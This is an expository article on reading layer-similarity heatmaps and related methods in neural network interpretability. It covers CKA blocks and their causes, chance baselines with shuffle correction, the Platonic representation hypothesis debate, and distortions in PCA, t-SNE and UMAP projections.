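The axes may also include intermediate steps, not only layers. Nguyen and colleagues recorded every such step in their image networks, so their grids have far more rows than the networks' stated number of layers.

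### What readers infer from the patterns

A band that fades gradually away from the diagonal suggests that the layers rearrange the inputs a little at a time. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds this pattern with both cosine similarity and CKA in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

CKA compares how layers arrange inputs, so a bright square means that all the layers in a run arrange them similarly, even the first and last. Readers often take the square for a stage of processing, but very different operations can produce similar arrangements. *CAST* (2025) goes further than the evidence when it divides transformers into three phases this way and concludes that the phases represent "fundamentally different computational operations".

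*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) also reports three phases in 13 language models. Among pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8, it finds 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones. But any model has far more non-adjacent pairs in total. For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the ratio was 4.35. A heatmap with no blocks, only a diagonal band in which each layer resembles the five or six layers on either side, would give about the same ratio.

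The layers in a bright area are also not necessarily redundant, though many readers infer that they are. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives a counterexample from the OLMo model. Layer 16 hardly changed the direction of its input, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) describes models whose performance collapsed after they lost half their layers, even though the remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the original models.

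A checkerboard pattern usually reflects which activations the researcher put on the axes. In Nguyen and colleagues' networks, activations recorded after a residual addition resembled one another more than they resembled activations recorded between additions. The axes alternated between these two kinds of activation, so bright and dark cells alternated too.

A sudden edge appears where two neighbouring layers have very different rows in the grid. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) turns this into a number. With M as the grid of CKA scores, the score for the boundary between layers l and l+1 is

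$$\delta_l = \sqrt{\sum_j (M_{l+1,j} - M_{l,j})^2}$$

The paper treats large peaks as boundaries between compartments. In a 32-layer model, δ is about 0.28 whether the two rows differ by 0.05 in every cell or by 0.28 in a single cell, so interpreting a peak still requires looking at the grid. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds change points in CKA and reports that fine-tuning alters the layers at those points most.

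The choice of which vectors to record can also produce an edge in the heatmap. In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, CKA was near zero at RoBERTa's first layer because every text started with the same CLS vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a bright block to choose a band of layers but, more carefully than most papers, checks the limits of the band against four other measurements, including how strongly each layer's vocabulary scores concentrate on a few tokens.

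### How the colour scale changes the picture

Models A and B are invented examples with six layers each. In model A, the similarity between two layers falls by 0.02 with each layer of distance, so there are no boundaries. Model B has two real blocks, layers 1–3 and layers 4–6. Similarity is 0.98 between layers in the same block and 0.92 between layers in different blocks.

| Layers compared | Model A | Model B |
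|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On a colour scale from 0 to 1, every cell in both grids falls in the top tenth, so each grid looks like one solid bright square and model B's two blocks are invisible. On a scale from 0.90 to 1.00, model A's grid shows a bright band that fades into dark corners, and model B's shows two bright squares.

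A two-colour scale split at 0.95 can suggest blocks that do not exist. On this scale, layers 1–3 of model A form a solid bright square and so do layers 4–6, while six of the nine cells between them are dark. Layers 2–4 form an equally solid square, but a reader who expects two stages may overlook it.

Plotting programs often stretch the colours from the lowest to the highest value in each grid. Scores between 0.990 and 0.999 can then look as varied as scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and readers can't compare two grids by eye. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) avoids this by using one colour scale for all the grids in its main example.

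### A diagonal across 24 models

Wolfram and Schein tested whether the diagonal in their grids of mutual nearest neighbours scores could be an accident. Since most pairs of models differ in depth, they first had to define a diagonal for a rectangular grid. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one m, layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one count as "on the diagonal" when

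$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

They then compared the average score on and off this diagonal. An ordinary t-test gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but that test assumes independent cells, and neighbouring cells are correlated. They therefore cut each grid into overlapping 5-by-5 patches and reassembled random patches into 100,000 scrambled grids. This keeps the similarity between neighbouring cells but destroys any large-scale pattern. The p-value is the share of scrambled grids in which the gap between the two averages is at least as large as in the original grid. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with 10-by-10 patches.

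The diagonal also appeared with other numbers of neighbours, even with one. Agreement at matching depths was about as high in the middle of the models as at either end. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, matched those of Mistral-7B, which has 32, almost one to one. Many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one, and the late layers all resembled one another.

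The test is easier to pass when the two models differ greatly in depth. The diagonal is 32 of 1,024 cells for two 32-layer models, but as defined it covers 1,568 of 2,560 cells (61%) for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. A significant result for that pair therefore shows only that two corners of the heatmap are darker than the rest. The 24 models also include base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, which are not independently trained.

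The heatmap also depends on the texts given to the models. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of 100 characters, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled one another because they grouped strings with the same last few characters, while middle layers differed between models. The diagonal was weak when one model was given English books and the other German translations. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at all depths on web text, but their late layers differed on prompts that test instruction-following.

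### The blocks in image networks

In a 2020 study, Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets of many depths and widths. ResNets are image networks that, like transformers, use residual connections. The CKA grids of small networks had no large blocks, but those of deeper or wider networks had a large bright block, mostly in the later layers. The block also appeared in smaller networks when the researchers used less training data, which suggested that blocks arise when a network is large relative to its data.

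Inside the block, the first principal component explained most of each layer's variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. CKA weights components by their variance, so it mainly compared this component. When the researchers removed that component, the block almost vanished.

The layers in the block also seemed to do little. Linear probes for the image's class hardly improved from one layer to the next, and deleting units from the network's middle stage barely affected accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a block could indicate redundant modules. Puzzlingly, networks trained from different random starts all had a block, but the layers in one network's block were highly dissimilar to those in another's.

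*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) explains this by looking at individual images. Most had small values on the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one network the images with large values had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. The same images dominated throughout a network's block. Their activation vectors were unusually long and pointed in similar directions.

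A small group like this can determine CKA almost completely. Suppose that 1% of inputs share one direction in both layers and are 20 times as long as the rest. The other 99% have length 1, spread evenly over 50 dimensions, and their arrangements in the two layers are unrelated. The variance along the shared direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 20², or 3.96. The squared variances of the other 50 directions add up to only about 0.02, so in a large sample

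$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{3.96^2}{3.96^2 + 0.02} \approx 0.999$$

Without that 1% of inputs, CKA would be 0. If those inputs were only 5 times as long as the rest, CKA would still be about 0.76.

To test this explanation, the researchers removed the most dominant images and recomputed the grids for three training runs of a 164-layer ResNet. Removing the top 10% erased the blocks in all three runs, and in one run removing the top 1% was enough. They also made plain-coloured images by repeating the top-left pixel of dominant images, and these produced even longer activations than the originals. The network that responded to blue backgrounds responded much less to plain white.

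Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks. Adding a penalty during training for any first component that held more than 20% of a layer's variance eliminated them, with no loss of accuracy.

The result of the 2020 deletion experiment still holds because it does not depend on CKA. But the bright square mostly reflected a minority of the images and gave little information about how the layers arranged the others. Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small image datasets, and say that language models need to be studied separately.

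### Whether blocks in language models have the same cause

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found blocks in the Pythia family of language models. The CKA grid for the 6.9-billion-parameter version had three blocks: the first three layers, the final layer alone, and everything in between. Blocks also appeared when they compared this model with two smaller ones. The middle layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter version, however, had low similarity to those of the other large versions, possibly because its attention heads are unusually small.

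Massive activations are an obvious possible cause of the blocks. Each row in Brown and colleagues' matrices is a token, and they did not exclude the first token of each sequence. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that, in nearly all the models it tested, over 98% of vocabulary items produce massive activations in the intermediate layers when they come first in the text. The first token would therefore be the dominant row in nearly every language model, whereas the dominant images differed between image networks. This could explain why the Pythia blocks also appear when different models are compared, but so could a real similarity in how the models process text.

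*OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, computing the cosine similarity between one token's normalised activations at every pair of layers. For the first token in Mistral-7B, all layers after the second formed one block with similarities close to 1. In Llama-2-13B, the later layers formed several groups, with similarities of nearly 0.8 even between groups. The token at position 50 produced only a band of high similarity near the diagonal in both models.

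This shows that the first token can produce a block in a grid of its own cosine similarities, but CKA grids combine many tokens, so their blocks may have another cause. Brown and colleagues used debiased CKA, which weakens the influence of a single extreme token but still includes its inner products with other tokens. They did not recompute the grid without the first token, so the cause of the Pythia blocks is unresolved.

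Phang and colleagues fine-tuned three BERT-style models on 12 language tasks. RoBERTa and ALBERT developed an early and a late block of similar layers on almost every task, but ELECTRA mostly did not. The grids compare only CLS vectors, which all come from the first token, so a contrast between the first token and the others cannot be the cause of these blocks.

Phang and colleagues tested whether the late block was necessary by feeding activations from an earlier layer straight into the classifier. Without its top four layers, RoBERTa scored 95.5 on restaurant and business reviews, compared with 96.1 for the full model. Removing almost any number of layers made ELECTRA perform very badly. The blocks were therefore a useful hint about which layers were necessary for each task. The researchers did not remove influential texts, so a few such texts could still account for the blocks.

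### A grid of points inside layers

Lee and colleagues started from a much finer grid, which compares their 11 recording points in every layer, six from attention and five from the feedforward step. A 32-layer model has 352 such points, which form 61,776 pairs.

The heatmaps for OLMo 3 7B show how much the average similarity score for each pair of layers had changed from the base model at six stages of reasoning training. Red cells mark pairs that became more similar and blue cells mark pairs that became less similar. Layers 8–14 gradually grew less similar to the rest of the model. Similarity among these seven layers rose early in training, then fell below its starting level.

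A cell for two different layers averages 121 comparisons. A change of 0.06 could mean that all of them shifted slightly, or that 12 shifted by 0.6 and the others stayed the same. The colour scale stops at ±0.06, so larger changes look the same as changes of 0.06.

The researchers selected layers using the coordinates they had derived from the full grid, not by eye from this map, and then copied those layers into other models. When they instead chose layers by the largest changes in CKA profiles, the copied layers gave lower accuracy in all 18 comparisons.

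### Checks to ask for

The pattern in a heatmap can depend on the input, so a reader should also look at grids for other texts, preferably of a different kind. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks trained on everyday photographs and found that the blocks remained with slightly corrupted versions of the same pictures, but the grids looked substantially different with scans of tissue samples.

Training the same architecture with different seeds can show whether a pattern comes from the architecture or from one run. The image blocks differed between seeds, which was the first clue that they had been misinterpreted. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so researchers may only be able to repeat the fine-tuning. Phang and colleagues did this with ALBERT and found similar late layers in both runs, but both runs started from the same pretrained weights.

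Checking for influential inputs requires no training. For each layer in a block, the researcher can compute the share of variance in the first principal component and list the rows with the largest values on it. They can then recompute the grid without the top 1% of those rows, then without the top 10%, and compare each result with a grid that leaves out the same number of random rows. If the rows are tokens, another version should leave out the first token of every text.

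A second score helps most if it comes from a different family. Nguyen and colleagues also tried CKA with Gaussian and cosine kernels. The blocks were weaker, but every version was sensitive to the dominant images, so switching kernels would not have exposed the cause. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares two Gemma models using several scores, which show different patterns across the layers. Wolfram and Schein list Brown and colleagues' work among studies whose score did not reveal a diagonal. But the two groups also used different models, texts and tokens, so the score may not be the only reason that Wolfram and Schein found a diagonal and Brown and colleagues found blocks.

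## Chance similarity and the search for the best-matching layer

Two layers filled with independent random numbers can have a CKA of 0.5 or even 0.9. This chance baseline, the score that unrelated activations get, depends on the type of score, the number of inputs and often the width of the layers. It also rises when researchers compare many pairs of layers and report only the best one. Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them to compare, so chance alone can make them look more alike than smaller ones.

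### Why unrelated activations do not score zero

Ordinary CKA is too high for unrelated data because it counts each input's similarity to itself. With n rows and d columns of independent random numbers with variance 1, each of these n self-similarities adds about d² to the numerator, while the other products mostly cancel. The denominator is about nd² + n²d, so

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d/n}{1 + d/n}$$

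Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline. Each of an input's k neighbours in one layer has a k in n − 1 chance of also being its neighbour in the other, so the expected score is k/(n − 1), as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The width of the layers makes no difference. These are the baselines for 1,024 inputs:

| Columns | Linear CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) |
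|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions than they have columns, so the participation ratio roughly replaces d in the formula. With 2,048 texts, a layer with 4,096 columns but a participation ratio of 100 has a chance CKA of about 0.05, rather than the 0.67 the formula gives for d = 4,096. The formula is therefore a poor guide to any particular model, and researchers need to estimate the baseline from the activations themselves.

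Related layers get inflated scores too. Suppose two layers would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. In a simple model with evenly spread data, their ordinary CKA is about 0.63 when the layer width d equals the number of inputs n, and about 0.92 when d is eight times n. Gröger and colleagues prove that ordinary CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value.

Debiased CKA and RSA both average about zero for unrelated data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared a random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended strongly on the number of columns, while debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity.

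### Reporting the best of 1,280 pairs

Researchers comparing two models rarely know in advance which layers should match, so they often score every pair of layers and report the highest value. For models with 32 and 40 layers, that is the highest of 1,280 scores.

The highest of many chance scores is well above their average. If the 1,280 scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.6 for the 144 scores from two 12-layer models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of independent comparisons is smaller, but it still tends to grow as models get deeper.

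Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the chance baseline more when chance scores vary more. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the standard deviation for mutual nearest neighbours is only about 0.001 if the inputs are treated as independent. Searching 1,280 pairs would then raise the baseline from 0.010 to about 0.013. With ordinary CKA, the search also favours layers with many effective dimensions, because their baseline is already higher.

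### Correcting a score by shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by breaking the link between the two models' inputs and repeating the whole analysis:

1. Score every pair of layers and reduce the grid to the number the study will report, such as the maximum. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in the second model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Text 17 in the first model might now be paired with text 803 in the second.
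3. Score every pair of layers again and take the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with K different shuffles. The researchers recommend at least 200.
5. Sort the K shuffled values together with T. The threshold τ is the value at position 0.95(K + 1), rounded up, which is the 191st of 201 when K is 200.
6. Rescale the original value:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

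If the best CKA is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.55, the corrected score is 0.07/0.45, or about 0.16. A score of 1 stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25 and d equal to n, the threshold is just over 0.5, so rescaling 0.63 gives about 0.25, close to the true value.

Shuffling changes only which inputs are paired, so each model keeps its width and its outlier dimensions. All layers need the same shuffle to preserve the similarities among each model's own layers. The order of operations also matters. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with the number of layers.

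The procedure works with any similarity score. It takes little compute for scores that compare inputs with each other, because each shuffle only reorders a stored table. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles for linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers, or about 26 seconds for 1,280 pairs. CCA and Procrustes need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

The statistical guarantee depends on the inputs being interchangeable, which tokens from the same text are not. A researcher who uses tokens as rows therefore has to restrict the shuffles to preserve the grouping, or the threshold may be too low.

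### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues used their correction to retest the well-known Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

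They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. Some networks that learn which observations occur together would then end up with

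$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. The right-hand side is the same for images and sentences, so the arrangement would be too. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and captions do not carry the same information.

The main test in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and their captions to language models. It measured agreement by mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10 and took the maximum over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, which is 16 times the chance baseline but far below the maximum of 1. The paper leaves open whether this counts as strong agreement.

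Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs, each consisting of a vision model and a language model. The number of columns ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes result covers only 48 pairs.

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
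| Gaussian-kernel CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Much of the apparent convergence in CKA therefore came from comparing wider and deeper models. Debiasing had already removed most of the effect of width, so the trend that remained in debiased CKA probably came from the search over layers. The correction weakens the claim that overall similarity grows with capability, but a correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend, and all 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance by both kinds of score.

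Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. Their evidence about distances is weaker because it comes from CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel. The score was close to 1 before correction and about 0 afterwards, but with a kernel that narrow, nearly every input is similar only to itself, so the test has little chance of detecting shared distances.

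### Replies and further objections

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that Gröger and colleagues changed both whether the measure compared near or far inputs and whether it used neighbour lists or numerical distances. To separate the two changes, it connects all inputs for each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two models share. After the same correction for chance, this score also rose with capability. The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

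The tree is a less global measure than it seems. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of all its links. The paper's results on distances are more informative. It multiplied each shared link or neighbour by

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{t}\right)$$

where D_X and D_Y are the rescaled distances in the two models. If the distances differ by 10%, w is 0.91 at t = 1 but less than 0.0001 at t = 0.01. Similarity fell and the trend flattened as t decreased. This supports the view that exact distances do not converge, although few independently trained models could pass the strictest version.

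*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* defends the hypothesis with a different kind of evidence. For each word or image class, it finds the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word or class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including for words not used in the fit. Adding a rotated word direction to the image part of a vision-language model changed which object the model named. A rotation preserves distances, so this evidence is closer to the original hypothesis than shared neighbour lists are. But it concerns directions that affect the output, which can match even if the models arrange their inputs differently.

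Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) criticise neighbour scores in *Back into Plato's Cave* because the 10 nearest neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, which may include quite unrelated things. When they kept k at 10 but enlarged the pool of possible neighbours to 15 million, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger pools, so the larger pool alone does not explain the drop.

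A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance baseline. Koepke and colleagues reply that a large multiple of a tiny baseline is not evidence of convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. In a pool of a million, the trend with capability disappeared at k = 10 but returned when they set k to 1% of the pool. They conclude that the local agreement that remained after the correction is agreement about broad categories.

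Huh and colleagues expected the amount of information that images and captions share to limit agreement between vision and language models, and they found higher scores with more detailed captions. In Koepke and colleagues' experiments, scores stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and they remained well below the scores between two vision models. Recent language models also fell short of the original trend when the researchers measured capability with reasoning and knowledge tests, though the trend partly continued on two language benchmarks. The researchers did not improve the vision models at the same time, so their results do not rule out convergence when both kinds of model improve.

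### Trends and levels

The surviving trend in neighbour scores is compatible with Wu and Khosla's finding that language models agree less about close sentences than about sentences overall. They explain that the two results concern different questions. Suppose two weak models score 0.05 on local agreement and 0.50 on overall agreement, and two strong models score 0.10 and 0.50. Local agreement is lower than overall agreement in both pairs, but only local agreement rises with capability.

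*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) compares images with text and also finds higher agreement at the coarse scale, with the centres of clusters matching better than the points within them. Like Wu and Khosla's, this result concerns how high the agreement is, rather than how it changes, so it is compatible with a rising trend in neighbour scores.

### Baselines for layers of the same model

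Shuffling tests whether two sets of activations have any relationship. Layers of the same model always do, because each layer adds its output to its input. Nearly every cell in a layer heatmap would therefore pass the test, even in an untrained model. The correction would also hardly change the heatmap. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, a CKA of 0.98 becomes 0.93/0.95, which still rounds to 0.98.

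Shuffling also doesn't help detect blocks caused by a few dominant inputs. Those inputs have unusually long vectors in both layers, and shuffling breaks that match, so their influence on CKA counts as similarity above chance.

An untrained model with the same architecture is a stricter baseline, because its layers also share a residual stream. *Convergence Without Understanding* uses random models in a comparison between models. It attributes part of the similarity to shared architecture and the rest to shared data statistics, which it argues are not evidence of a common model of reality. Huh and colleagues could reply that the shared model they propose consists of statistics about which events occur together.

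Untrained models are an imperfect control, because Cárdenas Piepereit found that their CKA can be higher than that of trained ones. The method used to make a random model can also determine the result, as Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show with image networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They also test another remedy, which removes the similarity already present in the inputs.

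Let K⁰ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs and K the table for a layer. Cui and colleagues subtract as much of K⁰ as a linear regression can explain:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle}$$

They do the same for the other layer, remove any negative eigenvalues so that the results are valid Gram matrices, and compute CKA. In their first example, CKA was 0.99 between the first layers of two random networks and 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained network and its copy. The example used only 20 images, so some of the original similarity may have come from the small sample.

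A larger test compared a network trained on ImageNet photographs with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures. It counted how many of these pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. The random networks were made either by adding heavy noise to trained weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer.

| Part of the network | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
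|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

At block 3, ordinary CKA detected every trained pair when compared with one random baseline and none when compared with the other. The correction removed this dependence on the choice of baseline up to block 4. In deeper blocks, both scores detected almost no pairs. This may be a weakness of the method, but networks trained on different pictures may also have less in common in those blocks.

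Cui and colleagues also compared every pair of layers across networks trained from different random starts. Each layer was most similar to the layer at the same position in the other network, with or without the correction, so input similarity alone does not explain this pattern.

To use the method on a language model, a researcher must first choose how to measure the similarity between two raw texts. Word overlap and the token vectors before the first layer are both reasonable choices, but they remove different things. Two layers that both preserve the arrangement of the input vectors really are similar, so subtracting that similarity makes sense only if the researcher wants to know what else they share.

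## Projecting layers into two dimensions

A similarity score reduces a pair of layers to one number, so it doesn't show where each layer places individual texts. To see this, researchers use a projection, which turns each row of an activation matrix into a point on a scatterplot. Points close together should represent texts with similar activations. But two dimensions can't preserve all the distances in a space of thousands of dimensions, so every method distorts some of them.

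### Why distortion is unavoidable

Suppose five texts have activations that are all 1 apart, which is possible in four or more dimensions. In a plane, three of them can form an equilateral triangle, but a fourth point equally far from all three has to sit at the triangle's centre, only 0.58 from each corner. The most even arrangement of five points is a regular pentagon, whose diagonals are 1.62 times as long as its sides. Each text then seems to have two close neighbours and two distant ones, but which texts end up as neighbours is arbitrary.

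Real activations can come close to this case, because distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal.

Even when a plot doesn't have to preserve exact distances, it often cannot preserve which points are neighbours. Suppose one text is a close neighbour of ten others that are not neighbours of one another. If neighbours on a plot are points within a given radius of each other, a point can have at most five neighbours that are not also neighbours of one another. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for nearly all possible patterns of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed grows with log n. Real activations are probably more orderly than most of these patterns, so researchers still have to measure how much neighbour information each plot loses.

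### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) centres the columns and plots each text by its positions along the first two principal components, the directions of greatest variance. With W as the two directions and λ_i as the variance along component i,

$$Z = XW, \qquad \text{share of variance shown} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

PCA keeps as much of the variance as any linear projection to two dimensions can. It can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so groups that are far apart on the plot are at least as far apart in the original space. Groups that overlap on the plot may still be well separated along a later component.

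The share of variance that a plot keeps shows how much it leaves out. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) projected 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs. A language model had turned each paragraph into a vector of 768 numbers, and the first two components held 6.6% of the variance. For the five equidistant texts, every direction has the same variance, so any plane holds 50% and the software's choice of plane is arbitrary. For 200 equidistant texts, any plane holds about 1%.

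The main choice is whether to rescale the columns before projecting. Without rescaling, a single text with a massive activation can dominate the first component and leave all the others clumped together.

### t-SNE

t-SNE tries to keep each text's neighbours close and largely ignores longer distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps. It first turns the distances from text i to all other texts into probabilities:

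$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{P_{j|i} + P_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The width σ_i differs from text to text. The algorithm adjusts it until the probabilities reach a chosen perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. It then computes similar values for the points y on the plot, and moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch L:

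$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}, \qquad L = \sum_{i \ne j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Placing two neighbours far apart makes L much larger, because P is large and Q small. Placing two unrelated texts close together costs little.

Perplexity is the most important setting. Low values tend to give many small clumps, and higher values show broader groups. The starting positions also matter, because the algorithm stops at the first arrangement that it can't improve with small movements. de Bodt and colleagues recommend informative starting positions over random ones.

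For the five equidistant texts, every P_ij is 1/20 at any perplexity. Matching this exactly in a plane requires putting all five points in the same spot.

### UMAP

UMAP connects each text to its k nearest neighbours. The connection to the closest neighbour gets full weight, and the other weights fall with distance at a rate that depends on how crowded the area around the text is. The algorithm then pulls connected points together, while a general repulsion pushes points apart, until the layout settles. The pull is stronger than in t-SNE, which makes clusters more compact. De Bodt and colleagues consider this the main difference between the two methods.

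In UMAP, the number of neighbours plays the role that perplexity plays in t-SNE. The minimum distance controls how tightly points can pack, so it changes how dense the clusters look.

### What a t-SNE or UMAP plot does not show

**Cluster size and density.** If two distant clusters have the same internal arrangement but one is ten times as wide as the other, t-SNE makes σ ten times as large in the wide cluster. The probabilities are then the same in both, so the plot doesn't show the difference in width. UMAP's weights adapt in a similar way. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) recommends two less common methods, densMAP and UMATO, which preserve distances and density better.

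Once two clusters are far enough apart in the original space, P is close to zero for every pair of texts with one in each cluster. These pairs add almost nothing to L, however far apart the clusters are, and affect the layout only through the denominator of Q, which pushes all points apart.

A t-SNE plot does not reliably show how distinct clusters are in the original data. Bergam and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the set of possible t-SNE plots unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of P by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 9 between them. Adding 99 gives 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and 10.39. The silhouette score, which measures separation and has a maximum of 1, falls from 0.67 to 0.04, yet t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clusters.

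This invariance can also help t-SNE reveal groups that noise would otherwise hide, because in high dimensions, independent noise of the same size in every text adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Earlier researchers proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the data. It is harder to infer from a plot which clusters exist in the data.

Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Different changes led to very different shapes in both t-SNE and UMAP plots. The researchers chose the changes deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often plots of real data are misleading.

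**Outliers.** The researchers also tested t-SNE on 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using sentence vectors from RoBERTa. When they added 220 artificial points designed to be every article's nearest neighbours, the silhouette score of the original articles on the t-SNE plot fell by half. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topics as distinct as before, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the other points. A text with a massive activation, which would dominate a PCA plot, could therefore look ordinary in a t-SNE plot.

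### Measuring the distortion

Common measures of a projection's quality compare the full space with the plot as if they were two layers. One is the mutual nearest neighbours score with k = 10. Another correlates the distances between points in the full space with those in the plot, as RSA does.

de Bodt and colleagues computed both for six methods on four datasets, including the Wikipedia paragraphs. t-SNE kept the most neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to match all distances directly, did best on the correlation. But on the Wikipedia data these two produced fuzzy clouds, while t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. A good score on one measure therefore does not make a plot useful for every purpose. The best achievable value is also usually unknown, so it is hard to say whether a given score is good enough.

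Judging a plot by how well it separates labelled groups is riskier. *Classes are Not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) points out that one class may form several clusters in the full space, or several classes may form one. A plot that neatly separates nouns from verbs could therefore be less faithful to the full space than one that mixes them.

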